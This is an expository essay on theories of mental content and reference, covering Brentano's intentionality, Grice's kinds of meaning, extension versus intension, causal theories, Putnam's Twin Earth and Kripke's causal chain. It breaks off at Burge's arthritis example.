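# What an internal representation is of: reference, misrepresentation and empty concepts

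## Representations, their content, and what a theory of content must explain

A representation is a state or structure inside a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. One example is the belief that today is Tuesday. Another, on the usual view in neuroscience, is the firing of certain cells in a rat's brain that registers where the rat is. Philosophers call this property of standing for something "intentionality", or aboutness (the word has no special link with intending to do something). The modern debate goes back to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that all mental states have intentionality and nothing physical does.

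Intentionality is puzzling because a thought occurs inside somebody's head, yet it can be about something that is elsewhere, has not happened or does not exist. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives as examples thoughts about an apple in a rucksack, a mountain in Tibet, the future explosion of the sun and Harry Potter. Psychologists and neuroscientists routinely use representations to explain behaviour without a settled account of how representations can be about things, and philosophers have several accounts but no agreement. Much of the philosophical work concerns concepts, the representations that serve as components of thoughts. The concept of water, for example, is the component that all of a person's thoughts about water share. But the question also arises for any system that might have internal representations, such as an animal, a computer or a language model.

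### Vehicle and content

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing or a row of ink marks. Its content is what it represents. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine, p1 and p2, cause a third, p3. One mapping, the realisation function, links these physical states to symbols s1, s2 and s3, which might be numerals. A second mapping, the interpretation function f, assigns a number to each symbol. The machine adds if, whatever the inputs, f(s3) = f(s1) + f(s2). For example, the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the state that stands for 5. The causal relations hold only among the vehicles, not among the numbers they represent.

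One could describe every cause and effect inside the machine, or inside a brain, without mentioning content, which raises the question of what content is good for. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, answers that content relates what happens inside a system to the surroundings in which the system succeeds or fails. For example, a man might miss his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. The belief would have caused the same unhurried walk if it had been true. He misses the train because the content of his belief does not match the actual time, and if he is wrong by fifteen minutes, that explains why he reaches the platform about fifteen minutes late.

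### Types, tokens and words

Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" contains three words if we count types, which are general sorts of thing, and ten if we count tokens, which are their particular instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* uses the line to introduce this distinction, which C. S. Peirce named. Mental representations also have types and tokens. Somebody who thinks about birds on two occasions uses two tokens of one type, as Shea (2024) explains in *Concepts*. The distinction matters for error because if the content of each token were whatever caused it, no token could be wrong. Error requires a type whose content stays the same across occasions, so that a particular token can fail to fit that content.

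A concept is also different from the information that a person stores with it. Shea uses "concept" for the representation itself and "conception" for the stored information. Many people believe that tomatoes are vegetables and not fruit. Their conception of tomatoes contains a mistake, but the mistake is about tomatoes, so they must have a concept of tomatoes.

The concept of a dog is different from the English word "dog". The word is a sound or written mark that speakers share and can look up, while the concept is part of each thinker's mind. A thinker may have the concept before learning the word, since infants appear to represent a good deal about their surroundings before they speak. Words and concepts both have content, and much of the theory discussed below began as theory about words, but an account of one may not apply to the other.

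### Natural and non-natural meaning

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". When a doctor says that a patient's spots mean measles, the statement is true only if the patient has measles. Grice called this natural meaning. When a passenger says that three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full, the statement can be true even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is not full. Grice called this non-natural meaning.

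He offered further tests. We can restate the remark about the spots as "The fact that the patient has those spots means that he has measles" without changing its sense, but restating the remark about the bell in this way does change its sense. The fact that somebody rang three times may be good evidence that the bus is full, but that is different from saying that three rings are the signal for a full bus. Also, somebody meant something by the bell, or should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

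Smoke means fire in the natural sense of "means". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that natural meaning holds only against background conditions. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, but smoke in a theatre that owns a smoke machine may not. Natural meaning cannot be false, because smoke produced without fire, like the theatre's, does not mean fire at all.

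Thoughts, like sentences, can be false, so their meaning must be non-natural. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain thought by cause and effect, because causes and effects seem to supply natural meaning, as when the number of rings in a stump means that the tree grew for that many years. Making the connection probabilistic does not help much by itself. Smoke from a window raises the probability of a fire in the house without guaranteeing it, and a neuron's firing raises the probability that a horizontal line is in view. Scientists call such correlations information. But when a correlation fails on some occasion, that is only an exception to a pattern, and nothing so far makes it an error. Causal theories of content, which hold that an internal representation has its content because of what causes it, therefore need a further condition under which a dependable effect can be mistaken.

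### Derived and underived meaning

The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a junction means stop, because people have agreed to use them that way. Such meaning is derived, in that the signs get it from minds that already have thoughts about percentages and stopping. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, pictures and signposts also appear to have derived meaning, and so do spoken words, which would be mere sounds if no speaker or community had given them a meaning.

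Grice's own theory shows how the derivation might go. A man shown a photograph of his wife in another man's arms will draw his conclusion whether or not he thinks anyone wanted him to. If he is shown a drawing of the same scene, his conclusion depends largely on whether he thinks the artist is telling him something or just doodling. Grice concluded that a person means something non-naturally by an utterance when the person intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

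Grice's account may be right about utterances, but it takes for granted the contents of intentions and of the recognition of intentions. If "cat" is about cats because it makes people think of cats, we still have to explain what makes those thoughts about cats, and we cannot give the same answer again. Saying that the thoughts call up images of cats does not help, because we would then have to explain what makes the images represent cats. Shea draws the usual conclusion that some mental representations must have underived content, which they do not get from the content of anything else.

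Some philosophers reverse the order and start from public signals. Shea mentions attempts to derive the content of utterances directly from the behavioural dispositions of speakers and hearers, and others have applied similar methods to the mating calls of toads and the alarm cries of vervet monkeys. Such signals may well have content that does not depend on the signaller's thoughts. The reversal looks less promising as a general account of thinking, because creatures that think appear to have evolved before communication systems, and some animals that think may have no signalling system rich enough to give their thoughts content.

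### What a representation is of, and what makes it so

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, so likeness cannot be what makes it a photograph of Judy. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped start the present interest in causal theories, pointed out that Judy, not Trudy, played the right part in producing the photograph. We might learn from a caption on the back that the picture is of Judy, but the caption does not make it so, since the picture would still be of her if somebody had written "Trudy" there.

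The same two questions apply to mental representations. A neuroscientist who reports that cells in a rat's hippocampus represent places has said what the cells represent, but not what makes them represent places rather than, say, patterns of sensory stimulation. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, gives a purer case, the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth. Tarski showed how to state the condition under which each sentence of a formal language is true, by building up from the things that satisfy the language's simplest expressions. His theory includes the fact that cats satisfy "x is a cat", but it doesn't explain what about those marks makes cats, and not dogs, satisfy them.

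Cummins also separates the question of why something has any meaning at all from the question of why it has the particular meaning it does. In practice the two tend to be answered together, because a theory of what gives a state its particular content also implies which states have content.

Scientists can say what a representation represents and leave philosophers to explain what gives it that content, as long as nobody disagrees about what it represents. But psychologists disagree about whether infants represent what other people believe or merely keep track of how those people behave. Shea notes that such disputes often continue even when the parties accept the same facts about what the infant responds to and how it acts. To settle such a dispute, one needs to know which of those facts fix content.

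### Naturalising content

To naturalise content is to explain what makes a representation be of something without using "means", "about", "refers" or any other word that presupposes content. Shea sets a strict requirement that the explanation connect content with properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. The last condition rules out terms such as "correct" and "ought", at least until the theory has explained them in permitted terms. Grice's account of utterances fails the test because it relies on intentions. So does the proposal that a group of neurons represents dogs because it fires when the animal recognises a dog, since recognising a dog is already a way of representing one. The proposal that the group represents dogs because it fires when there is a dog in front of the animal meets the requirement, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

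The programme is motivated by the view that aboutness is not one of the basic properties of things. Jerry Fodor, who did more than anyone to develop the programme, concluded that aboutness could be real only if it was ultimately something else. The programme does not require a word-for-word translation of talk about content into physics. Shea thinks it is enough that content has illuminating explanatory links to non-semantic properties and supervenes on the physical, meaning that content cannot differ without some physical difference inside the system or around it.

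Not everyone thinks that a naturalistic theory of content can succeed. Egan discusses the internal state that makes a frog flick out its tongue at a passing insect. Philosophers have variously said that this state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. She thinks that the natural facts don't settle which of these is right, and that the choice depends on the theorist's purpose. "Fly" suits a biologist explaining how frogs survive, while "small dark moving thing" may be better for somebody studying how the frog's eye works. If she is right, no natural relation is sufficient for content, because content depends partly on what a theorist wants to explain, which is not a fact about the frog. However, her case rests largely on the failures of existing theories, and she grants that one might respond to those failures by searching harder for a theory that works. Other philosophers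 ground content in conscious experience, and *Mental Content* (Schulte, 2023) treats theirs as one of the main approaches, alongside the causal and other naturalistic ones.

### Three demands on a theory

A theory of content must give the right object. A woman looks over the fence at her neighbour's dog and thinks that it needs a bath. Her thought is about the dog. It is not about the pattern of light on her retina, although that pattern is a nearer cause of the thought than the dog is, and a theory that cannot tell the two apart has gone wrong at the start. (For a concept, "the right object" can mean its extension, the things it is actually true of, or its intension, the condition that settles what it would be true of in other circumstances.)

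A theory of content must allow for error. Suppose a walker at dusk sees a fox and takes it for a dog. The fox has triggered the walker's concept of a dog, just as dogs do, but the walker is wrong. A theory has to explain why the concept means dog and not dog-or-fox, in which case the walker would have been right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Egan points out that error depends closely on having a definite object. A representation can be inaccurate only if something determines the condition under which it is accurate.

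A theory of content must also allow for concepts of things that do not exist. A walker who mistakes another animal for a dog still has a concept that is true of many actual dogs. Nobody is Santa Claus, yet a child who writes him a letter is thinking about him and not about nothing in particular. Egan's list of demands for neuroscience, where the contents in question are mostly edges, depths and the positions of objects, omits this one, but a theory of concepts must include it. Brentano described the difficulty in a 1911 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. If one thing is larger than another, both must exist, and the same is true of a cause and its effect. But when somebody thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. A theory that explains content by causal links must therefore say what the child's thought of Santa Claus is linked to.

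## Four senses in which a concept is of something

A child who writes to Santa Claus has a thought of Santa Claus. The thought is not true of anybody, and Santa Claus did not cause it, so "of" must mean something other than "true of" or "caused by" here. The word covers at least four relations. A concept can be of the things it is true of (the extensional sense), the things it would be true of in other circumstances (the intensional sense), whatever produced it or sets off its tokens (the causal sense), or whatever it purports to be of (the intentional sense). This list sorts notions that logicians and philosophers developed separately.

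Suppose a seventeenth-century court is trying Alice, a miller's widow. A farmer quarrelled with her, his cows fell ill, and he has told the judge that she is a witch. The judge and the farmer both grew up with stories about witches, and both use "witch" to mean a person with magical powers. Nobody has such powers. So what is the judge's concept of a witch a concept of? The answer is different for each of the four senses.

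### Extension and intension

The extension of a term is the set of things it is true of. Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) gives the example of "rabbit", whose extension is the set of rabbits. The extension of a concept is defined in the same way. The extension of the judge's concept is the empty set, so in the extensional sense it is a concept of nobody.

Putnam thought extension the least troublesome notion in the subject, but he pointed out that it idealises a good deal. "Rabbit" can also mean a coward, so strictly a word has an extension only when taken in a particular sense. "Witch" has the same complication, because some people now call themselves witches on account of their religion, and in that sense the word is true of them. Also, a thing either belongs to a set or does not, whereas many things are neither clearly trees nor clearly not trees. Putnam suggested that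 a serious formal treatment would need "fuzzy" sets, to which things can belong to a degree. (Alice is not a borderline case, since she has no magical powers at all.)

A concept's content must include more than its extension. The concepts of a unicorn and a witch are both true of nothing, so they have the same extension, but they are clearly different concepts. The standard example, which Putnam already called "timeworn", uses concepts that are true of something. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension. They still differ in meaning, because having a heart is different from having a kidney, and an animal could have had a heart without a kidney.

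What differs is the intension, the condition that settles what a concept would be true of in each possible circumstance. Logicians call a complete way that things might have been a possible world, and they usually write an intension as a function from possible worlds to sets. For a concept C,

I_C(w) = the set of all x in world w such that C is true of x in w.

The extension is the value of this function at the actual world, @. For the heart and kidney concepts, I_heart(@) = I_kidney(@), but in some possible world v an animal has a heart and no kidney, so I_heart(v) ≠ I_kidney(v). For the judge's concept, I_witch(@) is the empty set, while I_witch(w) contains Alice if w is a world in which she can sicken cows by magic. In the intensional sense, the judge's concept is of whoever has magical powers in a given possible world. This states a condition for the concept to apply and does not imply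 that merely possible witches exist somewhere.

The distinction is much older than the notation, and *Intensional logic*, a reference article, traces it to Aristotle's logic of general terms. "Men are mortal" means on an extensional reading that the class of men is inside the class of mortals, and on an intensional reading that mortality belongs to humanity.

Two concepts with the same extension can differ in intension, but on the definition just given, concepts with the same intension must have the same extension, because two functions that agree at every world agree at the actual one. Putnam complained that philosophers had taken this for granted without ever arguing for it. He objected mainly to combining it with the assumption that a speaker's psychological state determines which intension a word has, and he used his Twin Earth thought experiment to argue against holding both.

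### Causes

In the causal sense, Stampe's photograph is of Judy and not her identical twin, because Judy played the right part in producing it. David Kaplan had already made much the same point in *Quantifying In* (1968), using twins who sit separately for their portraits. He called the features that make a picture a likeness of someone its "descriptive content", and said that the chain of events that produced it determines its "genetic character". In his special use of "of", genetic character alone determines whom a picture is of.

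Kaplan's cases show that the person a picture resembles can differ from the person it is of. If witnesses describe a criminal to a police artist, the drawing is of the criminal, even if it looks nothing like him. If an artist instead combines common facial features, correctly expecting the result to look like somebody or other, the drawing is not of the person it happens to resemble, because he had no special part in its production. A composite made by putting one man's head on another man's body is of both men.

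A painter takes part in producing all of her paintings, but not all of them are of her. Kaplan therefore added that the person must "serve as object for the picture", as well as taking part in its production. He did not try to define this condition. A philosopher who hopes to naturalise content would have to define it, because being the object of a picture is very close to being what the picture is about.

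Concepts are more complicated than photographs because a concept has many tokens, each with its own causes. We can ask at least three causal questions about the judge's concept. The first is what caused this token of it, which was perhaps the sight of Alice or the clerk's reading of the charge. (A question, rather than a dog, can likewise cause a token of the concept of a dog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?") The second is what regularly causes its tokens, which is probably accusations, rumours and unexplained illness in cattle. The third is how he acquired the concept, which was from stories.

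Jesse Prinz's theory of concepts uses two of these relations. According to Artiga (2012), Prinz holds that things of a kind covary with a concept when, other things being equal, they cause tokens of it in all nearby possible worlds in which the thinker has the concept. Dogs covary in this way with most people's concept of a dog. Prinz adds a condition about what first caused the concept. Theorists disagree about what the causal relation connects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe took it to hold between individuals and Fodor took it to be a lawful relation between properties, while Fred Dretske appealed to the carrying of information.

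In the plain causal sense, without any such restrictions, the judge's concept is of Alice, the farmer and the old stories. Whether it is also of a real person the stories were originally about depends on how they began. Kaplan considers a picture based on the legend of Medusa. If the legend started in somebody's imagination, the picture is of no one, even if a snake-haired woman happens to exist. He leaves room for a different answer if the legend started when somebody misperceived a real woman. By the same reasoning, a picture based on the judge's stories might be of a real, forgotten villager or of nobody, and the judge could not tell which by examining his own thoughts.

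### What a concept purports to be of

The judge himself takes his concept to be of people with magical powers, not of the farmer or of stories. That is its object in the intentional sense, whether or not such people exist.

Kaplan describes something similar for names, among which he includes descriptions such as "the shortest spy". He treats all the sentences a person believes as an "inner story". A sufficiently detailed, or "vivid", name stands for one of the story's leading characters, even if the whole story is out of touch with reality. He distinguishes this from what the name denotes, which depends on its descriptive content, and from whom it is of, which depends on its history. For example, the farmer's expression "the witch who sickened my cows" is vivid to him but denotes nobody. If Alice's behaviour during the quarrel led him to form it, there is a fair case that it is of Alice.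 Kaplan holds that a name represents a real person to somebody only if it is vivid and both denotes and is of that person, so the farmer's expression represents no one.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe the purported object when it does not exist. *A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality* (Georgalis, 2022) contrasts the views of John Searle and Tim Crane. For Searle, a thought or desire has a content that sets conditions, and its intentional object is whatever meets them. Ponce de León wanted to find the Fountain of Youth, but nothing met the conditions, so his desire had no intentional object, only a purported one. Crane holds that every thought or desire has an intentional object, which in some cases does not exist. Crane's usage is convenient even for people who share Searle's view, because it gives a short name to what a thought purports to be about. Adopting it does not settle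 whether non-existent objects have any kind of being.

Intension is too coarse to replace purport, although it too can stay the same whether or not anything falls under the concept, as the condition for being a witch does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a discussion of hyperintensionality (differences in meaning finer than any difference in intension), gives an example in which your neighbour Mike is Jack the Ripper. If both names work as ordinary proper names, "Mike is Jack the Ripper" is true in every possible world in which he exists, and so is "Mike is Mike". You already knew that Mike is Mike, but learning that he is Jack the Ripper could save your life. So two thoughts can be true in the same possible worlds and still present their object to the thinker in different ways.

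### "Intensional" with an s and "intentional" with a t

The spelling invites confusion between two different properties. Intentionality, with a t, is aboutness, and thoughts, sentences and pictures have it. Intensionality, with an s, is in one common use a property of sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing an expression in it with another for the same thing can turn it from true to false, or if it can be true although something it mentions does not exist. (The same adjective also means "having to do with intensions", as in "the intensional sense".)

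"The constable is looking for a witch" is intensional, since he can look for one although there are none. "The constable arrested the miller's widow" is not intensional. If he arrested her, there was a woman to arrest, and if she is the woman whom the farmer saw at the well, then he arrested the woman whom the farmer saw at the well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* also notes that somebody can look for a member of his family "but no particular one", but cannot embrace a member of his family in that way. Likewise, the constable may be looking for a witch without having any particular person in mind.

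Roderick Chisholm proposed intensionality in 1957 as the mark of sentences that report intentional states, and he offered three tests for it. Such a sentence leaves open whether the thing it mentions exists. It can become false when we replace a name in it with another name for the same thing. If it contains a "that" clause, it leaves open whether the clause is true. "The judge believes that the witch sickened the cows" passes at least the first and third tests, since it implies neither that there is a witch nor that anybody sickened the cows.

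The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* argues that the proposal fails in both directions. Anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary saw Ajar, because "Ajar" was another name for Gary, and nobody could have seen him if he had not existed. So a report of seeing can fail to be intensional, although seeing somebody seems to be an intentional state. One can save the proposal by denying that seeing in this sense is intentional, but that is hard to accept. In the other direction, statements of natural law are intensional although they do not report intentional states. If it is a law that all Ps are Q, and everything that is Q happens to be R, it does not follow that it is a law that all Ps are R. Chisholm's tests are still useful for telling the senses of "of" apart, but they do not define aboutness.

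### Four tests

Two of the tests below come from Chisholm. They are whether the object must exist and whether one name for it can be replaced with another. The other two are whether the representation can be wrong about its object and whether its history matters. The test for error applies to the concept itself, not to mistaken beliefs that the thinker stores with it, such as the belief that tomatoes are vegetables.

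| Sense | What the judge's concept of a witch is of | Must the object exist? | Will another name for the same thing do? | Can the representation be wrong about it? | Does history matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensional | Nobody | Yes | Yes | No, since the concept is true of it by definition | Only if history helps to settle the intension |
| Intensional | Whoever has magical powers in each possible world | Only in the world in question | Only if the names agree in every possible world | No, for the same reason | Only if history helps to settle the intension |
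| Causal | Alice, the farmer and old stories | Yes, for actual causes | Yes for particular causes, but not always for lawlike relations | Yes | Yes for origins, but not for what would set off tokens |
| Intentional | People with magical powers | No | No | Yes, since there may be no such thing | Philosophers disagree |

The causal senses differ on substitution because a particular cause remains a cause under any name. If the sight of Alice set off the judge's thought, so did the sight of the miller's widow. Laws are more selective. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a compass, which carries information about the location of the North Pole. Even if polar bears live at the Pole, the compass does not carry information about where they live, because no law keeps them there. A causal theory that relies on laws can therefore imitate some of the selectiveness of thought, but not all of it. If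 temperature and atmospheric pressure vary together by law, a thermometer indicates both, whereas a person can have a belief about one but not the other.

The error column matters most for theories of content. To identify errors, we have to compare what a concept is true of with what causes its tokens. Applying a concept to something it is true of is always correct, and the causes alone don't settle whether any application is correct. When the judge applies his concept to Alice, he is mistaken because she is a cause of the token but lies outside the concept's extension. The walker who took a fox for a dog made the same kind of mistake, but the concept of a dog is true of many animals. The judge's concept is true of nobody, so he would be wrong whomever he applied it to.

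Swampman is a standard test case for whether history matters to content. He is created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and he matches a normal human being particle for particle. Many people feel that he would have thoughts, although he has no past. If content depends on origins, he has no thoughts, at least at first. Artiga explains that Prinz tries to avoid this result by appealing to what would cause tokens of a concept, rather than to what has caused them. But Prinz also sets a condition on what first caused the concept, and this may bring the problem back, because no dog has ever caused anything in Swampman. In the intentional sense, Kaplan's vivid names depend only on the thinker's current state of mind, which suggests that history is irrelevant to purport. Philosophers who think that history helps to fix what our thoughts are about would resist extending this from Kaplan's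 names to concepts in general.

### Disputes that turn on the word "of"

A historian who says that the witch trials were about real women need not disagree with one who says that they were about something that never existed. The first may mean that real women set off the accusations, and the second that the accusations purported to be of people with magical powers. They would disagree only if one of them denied that Alice existed or claimed that she could work magic.

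It is a worse confusion to argue that, since courts regularly applied the word "witch" to women like Alice, the word was true of those women, and so there were witches. This argument moves from what prompted people to use the word to its extension, which is what the word is true of. Without a further principle connecting the two, the same reasoning would make any sufficiently regular mistake true. "Phlogiston" is a harder case, because chemists applied the word in the presence of real substances and processes.

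The opposite mistake is to argue that nobody could have had a concept of witches, because there were no witches for it to be related to. The argument can start from a claim like the one in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* (Rupert, 2008), that when someone acquires a concept, an internal vehicle comes into a suitable causal or informational relation to "whatever that concept is a concept of". This is reasonable for the concept of a dog. But if we take "of" in the intentional sense, the judge's concept of a witch would require a relation to people with magical powers, and he plainly had the concept without one. A defender of causal theories can reply that such concepts get their content indirectly, perhaps from other concepts that do have suitable causes, such as the concept of a person. But that reply needs an account of how concepts combine, and it gives up the idea that each concept has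 a direct causal link to its own object.

Georgalis finds a similar ambiguity in questions about particular thoughts. In an example he takes from Saul Kripke, two men see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say that he is raking leaves. If asked whom they are thinking about, the men will say Jones, but an onlooker who knows the facts will say Smith. Georgalis thinks that neither answer is wrong, and that which one we want depends on whether we are asking what the men have in mind or what prompted their thought. This seems right, but it leaves out extension. In his other example, Sam sees a kumquat and says, "The orange on the table is small." A kumquat prompted the thought and Sam has an orange in mind, but to say that he has made a mistake, we also need the fact that the concept of an orange is not true of kumquats.

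Moving from one sense to another is not always a confusion. A causal theory claims that the right causes settle what a word or concept is true of. That is a substantive thesis, so it needs an argument. It also needs a way to pick out the right causes, since Alice helped to cause the judge's thought but was not a witch.

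## How Putnam's causal theory fixes reference

Before the 1970s, most philosophers of language explained what a word refers to without mentioning causes. On the description theory, speakers associate a description with each name or kind term, and the term refers to whatever fits the description. *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004) states the theory for names. A name refers to a thing if and only if that thing uniquely or best satisfies the description that competent speakers associate with the name. If nothing satisfies it, or many things do, the name refers to nothing.

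The theory explains how a word can refer to things the speaker has never encountered, since a description can fit a thing at any distance. It also gives the right result for the judge's word "witch", which is true of nobody because nobody fits the description. But it has trouble with things that do not fit their usual descriptions. Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, repeats the example of gold heated until it becomes a gas. The gas is not yellow, shiny or malleable, but it is still gold. A supporter could improve the description, but Putnam's 1975 argument implies that no improvement will be enough as long as the description is only in the speaker's head.

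Putnam traced the traditional view to two assumptions. The first is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a particular psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension. He took "psychological state" in a narrow sense, for states a person could be in no matter what else existed. Pain is narrow, but jealousy is not, because a woman cannot be jealous of her sister unless she has one. Together the assumptions imply that a speaker's narrow psychological state settles what her words are true of.

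### Twin Earth

Putnam asks us to imagine a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost identical to Earth and where people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar1, on Earth, and his Twin Earth counterpart, Oscar2, both call their local liquid "water", and the same feelings and thoughts run through their heads. The argument has four steps.

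1. Oscar1 and Oscar2 are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. If knowing a meaning is just being in such a state, "water" has the same meaning for both of them.
3. If meaning determines extension, "water" is then true of the same things for both of them.
4. But Oscar1's word is true of H2O and not XYZ, while Oscar2's is true of XYZ and not H2O.

Step 4 contradicts the conclusion of step 3, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

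Human bodies contain a great deal of water, so Oscar2 could not be an exact physical copy of Oscar1. This matters little to the argument, which requires only that their psychological states be the same. Another of Putnam's examples avoids the difficulty. Suppose that molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is here, and that people there make their pans from it and call it "aluminium". Shoppers on the two planets might have exactly the same thoughts about the pans, but the word is true of a different metal on each planet.

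Step 4 is easier to dispute. Perhaps "water" was true of both liquids in 1750, and its extension shrank when chemists learned to tell them apart. Putnam replies with the example of a piece of metal that would have passed every test for gold in Archimedes' time but that modern chemists can distinguish from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks he would have been wrong, because he meant that it had the same hidden nature as ordinary pieces of gold. If we had shown him that this piece separated into two metals when it melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, even without learning any modern chemistry. That prediction is plausible, but we cannot test it. Putnam admitted that we cannot be certain that words for kinds in ancient Greek worked like ours. He also assumed that later theories can describe the same things as earlier ones, only better, and thought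 that anybody who rejected this assumption should stop talking about extensions.

One could give up either of the two assumptions. The word "I" is a good case for giving up the second, since it has the same meaning for everybody but refers to a different person depending on who says it. For "water" and "elm", Putnam instead made the extension one component of the meaning, so that a difference in extension is automatically a difference in meaning. The Oscars therefore mean different things, although nothing in their thoughts would reveal it, and Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

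### Elms, beeches and experts

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that each was a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, just as a forester does, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and others can test whether a ring is gold. A buyer does not need to know the test, as long as he can rely on somebody who does. In the same way, a community may know how to recognise elms although most of its members do not. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate. "Chair" is more like a hammer, which one person can use, because any speaker can recognise a chair.

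Nobody was an expert on the chemistry of water in 1750, so experts cannot explain why the two Oscars refer to different liquids when they say "water". The difference comes from the liquids themselves. Putnam's two kinds of example therefore support separate claims, one that other people help to fix what a speaker's words are true of, and the other that hidden chemistry does. A theorist could accept either claim and deny the other.

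Putnam also said that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. On Shea's distinction, it would be better to say that his two conceptions were the same. He stored the same information about elms as about beeches, but kept the two sets apart. If a neighbour had told him that elms were dying of a disease, he would not have concluded that beeches were too.

### From a sample to a kind

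Putnam's positive theory starts with a sample. Somebody points to a glass and says, "This liquid is water." The speaker picks out the sample by pointing, and uses "liquid" to indicate roughly what sort of thing to attend to. "Water" then applies to whatever bears the relation Putnam calls sameL, short for "same liquid", to the sample. Two things stand in this relation if both are liquids and they share their important physical properties. Normally these are the properties of what the liquid is made of, and they explain how it looks and behaves. The speaker doesn't need to know what they are, and scientists may take centuries to find out.

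If s is the sample in the actual world, we can write the intension of "water" as

I_water(w) = the set of all x in world w such that x bears sameL to s.

The sample is the one in the actual world, whichever world w is. Otherwise "water" would be true of H2O in our world and of XYZ in a world where XYZ filled the lakes. Putnam holds that the second world contains no water, only something that looks like it. He called "water" rigid, using Saul Kripke's term. According to *Putnam on Natural-Kind Terms*, a term rigidly designates a thing if it designates that thing in every possible world where the thing exists, and never designates anything else. It follows, to the surprise of many philosophers, that if water is H2O, then it is H2O in every possible world, although nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word.

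A speaker who defines "water" by pointing at a glass may be pointing at gin, in which case they would not want the definition to be accepted. Putnam therefore says that the definition presupposes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community has called "water" on other occasions. If the presupposition is false, one of a series of "fallback" conditions applies. He does not list them, but his examples suggest what some of them might be. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different chemistry, and if both H2O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. If the samples had shared no hidden structure, a liquid would have needed only enough of the superficial features to count as water. Some diseases are like this, since their typical cases share only a group of symptoms.

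A kind term can also still refer when its users turn out to have been badly wrong about the kind. Putnam thinks that if cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, we should say that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. The word "cat" would still be causally linked to real things, the robots. But if everyone who seemed to see a cat had been hallucinating, there would never have been any cats.

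### Kripke's chain

Most people who use a word were not present when anybody pointed to a sample. Kripke first gave his account of how they acquire its reference for proper names. Somebody introduces a name at a "baptism", by pointing to a person or describing them. Other speakers hear the name and use it intending to refer to the same person as the speakers they heard it from, and so on down the chain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) compares this to borrowing, except that borrowers need not remember who lent them the name, as long as the chain exists.

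In Kripke's best-known example, the only thing most people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt really did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The description that people associate with "Gödel" would then fit Schmidt, so the description theory implies that they have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. Similarly, he argued that even if no prophet was ever inside a big fish, the story may have come to be told about a real man. If so, Jonah existed and the story about him is false.

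The chain partly explains which causes matter. A word's reference depends on the history that connects a speaker's use of it with its introduction, not on whatever prompts him to use it on a particular occasion, such as the fox that the walker took for a dog.

Kripke extended this account to kind terms such as "gold". Philosophers often speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory, but Ian Hacking argues that the two ended up with very different theories. He adds that Putnam came to reject even the label "causal theory of reference" and preferred to call his view historical or collective.

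### Electricity and its effects

In "Explanation and Reference" (1973), Putnam explains how the effects of something unobserved, such as electricity, can fix the reference of a term for it, even though nobody can point to the thing itself. He imagines standing beside Benjamin Franklin during the kite experiment. Franklin tells him that electricity is a quantity that behaves in some ways like a liquid, collects in clouds and rushes to the ground as lightning when enough of it has built up. Putnam can then use the word. He calls the occasion an "introducing event", and his later uses of "electricity" are causally connected to it even if he forgets it completely.

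Another speaker might learn the word "electricity" from a different description, such as one about currents and magnetic needles. The two speakers would still refer to the same thing, because each one's use goes back to an occasion when somebody singled out electricity as the cause of certain effects. In this version of the theory, descriptions help fix reference at the start, but speakers do not have to remember them afterwards. The description does not have to be exactly right either. Franklin's was not, but Putnam gives speakers the benefit of the doubt over reasonable mistakes.

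### From words to thoughts

As Putnam told the story, the Oscars' words refer to different things, but their narrow psychological states are the same. Tyler Burge argued in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) that what people think also depends on their surroundings. His main example is a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction.

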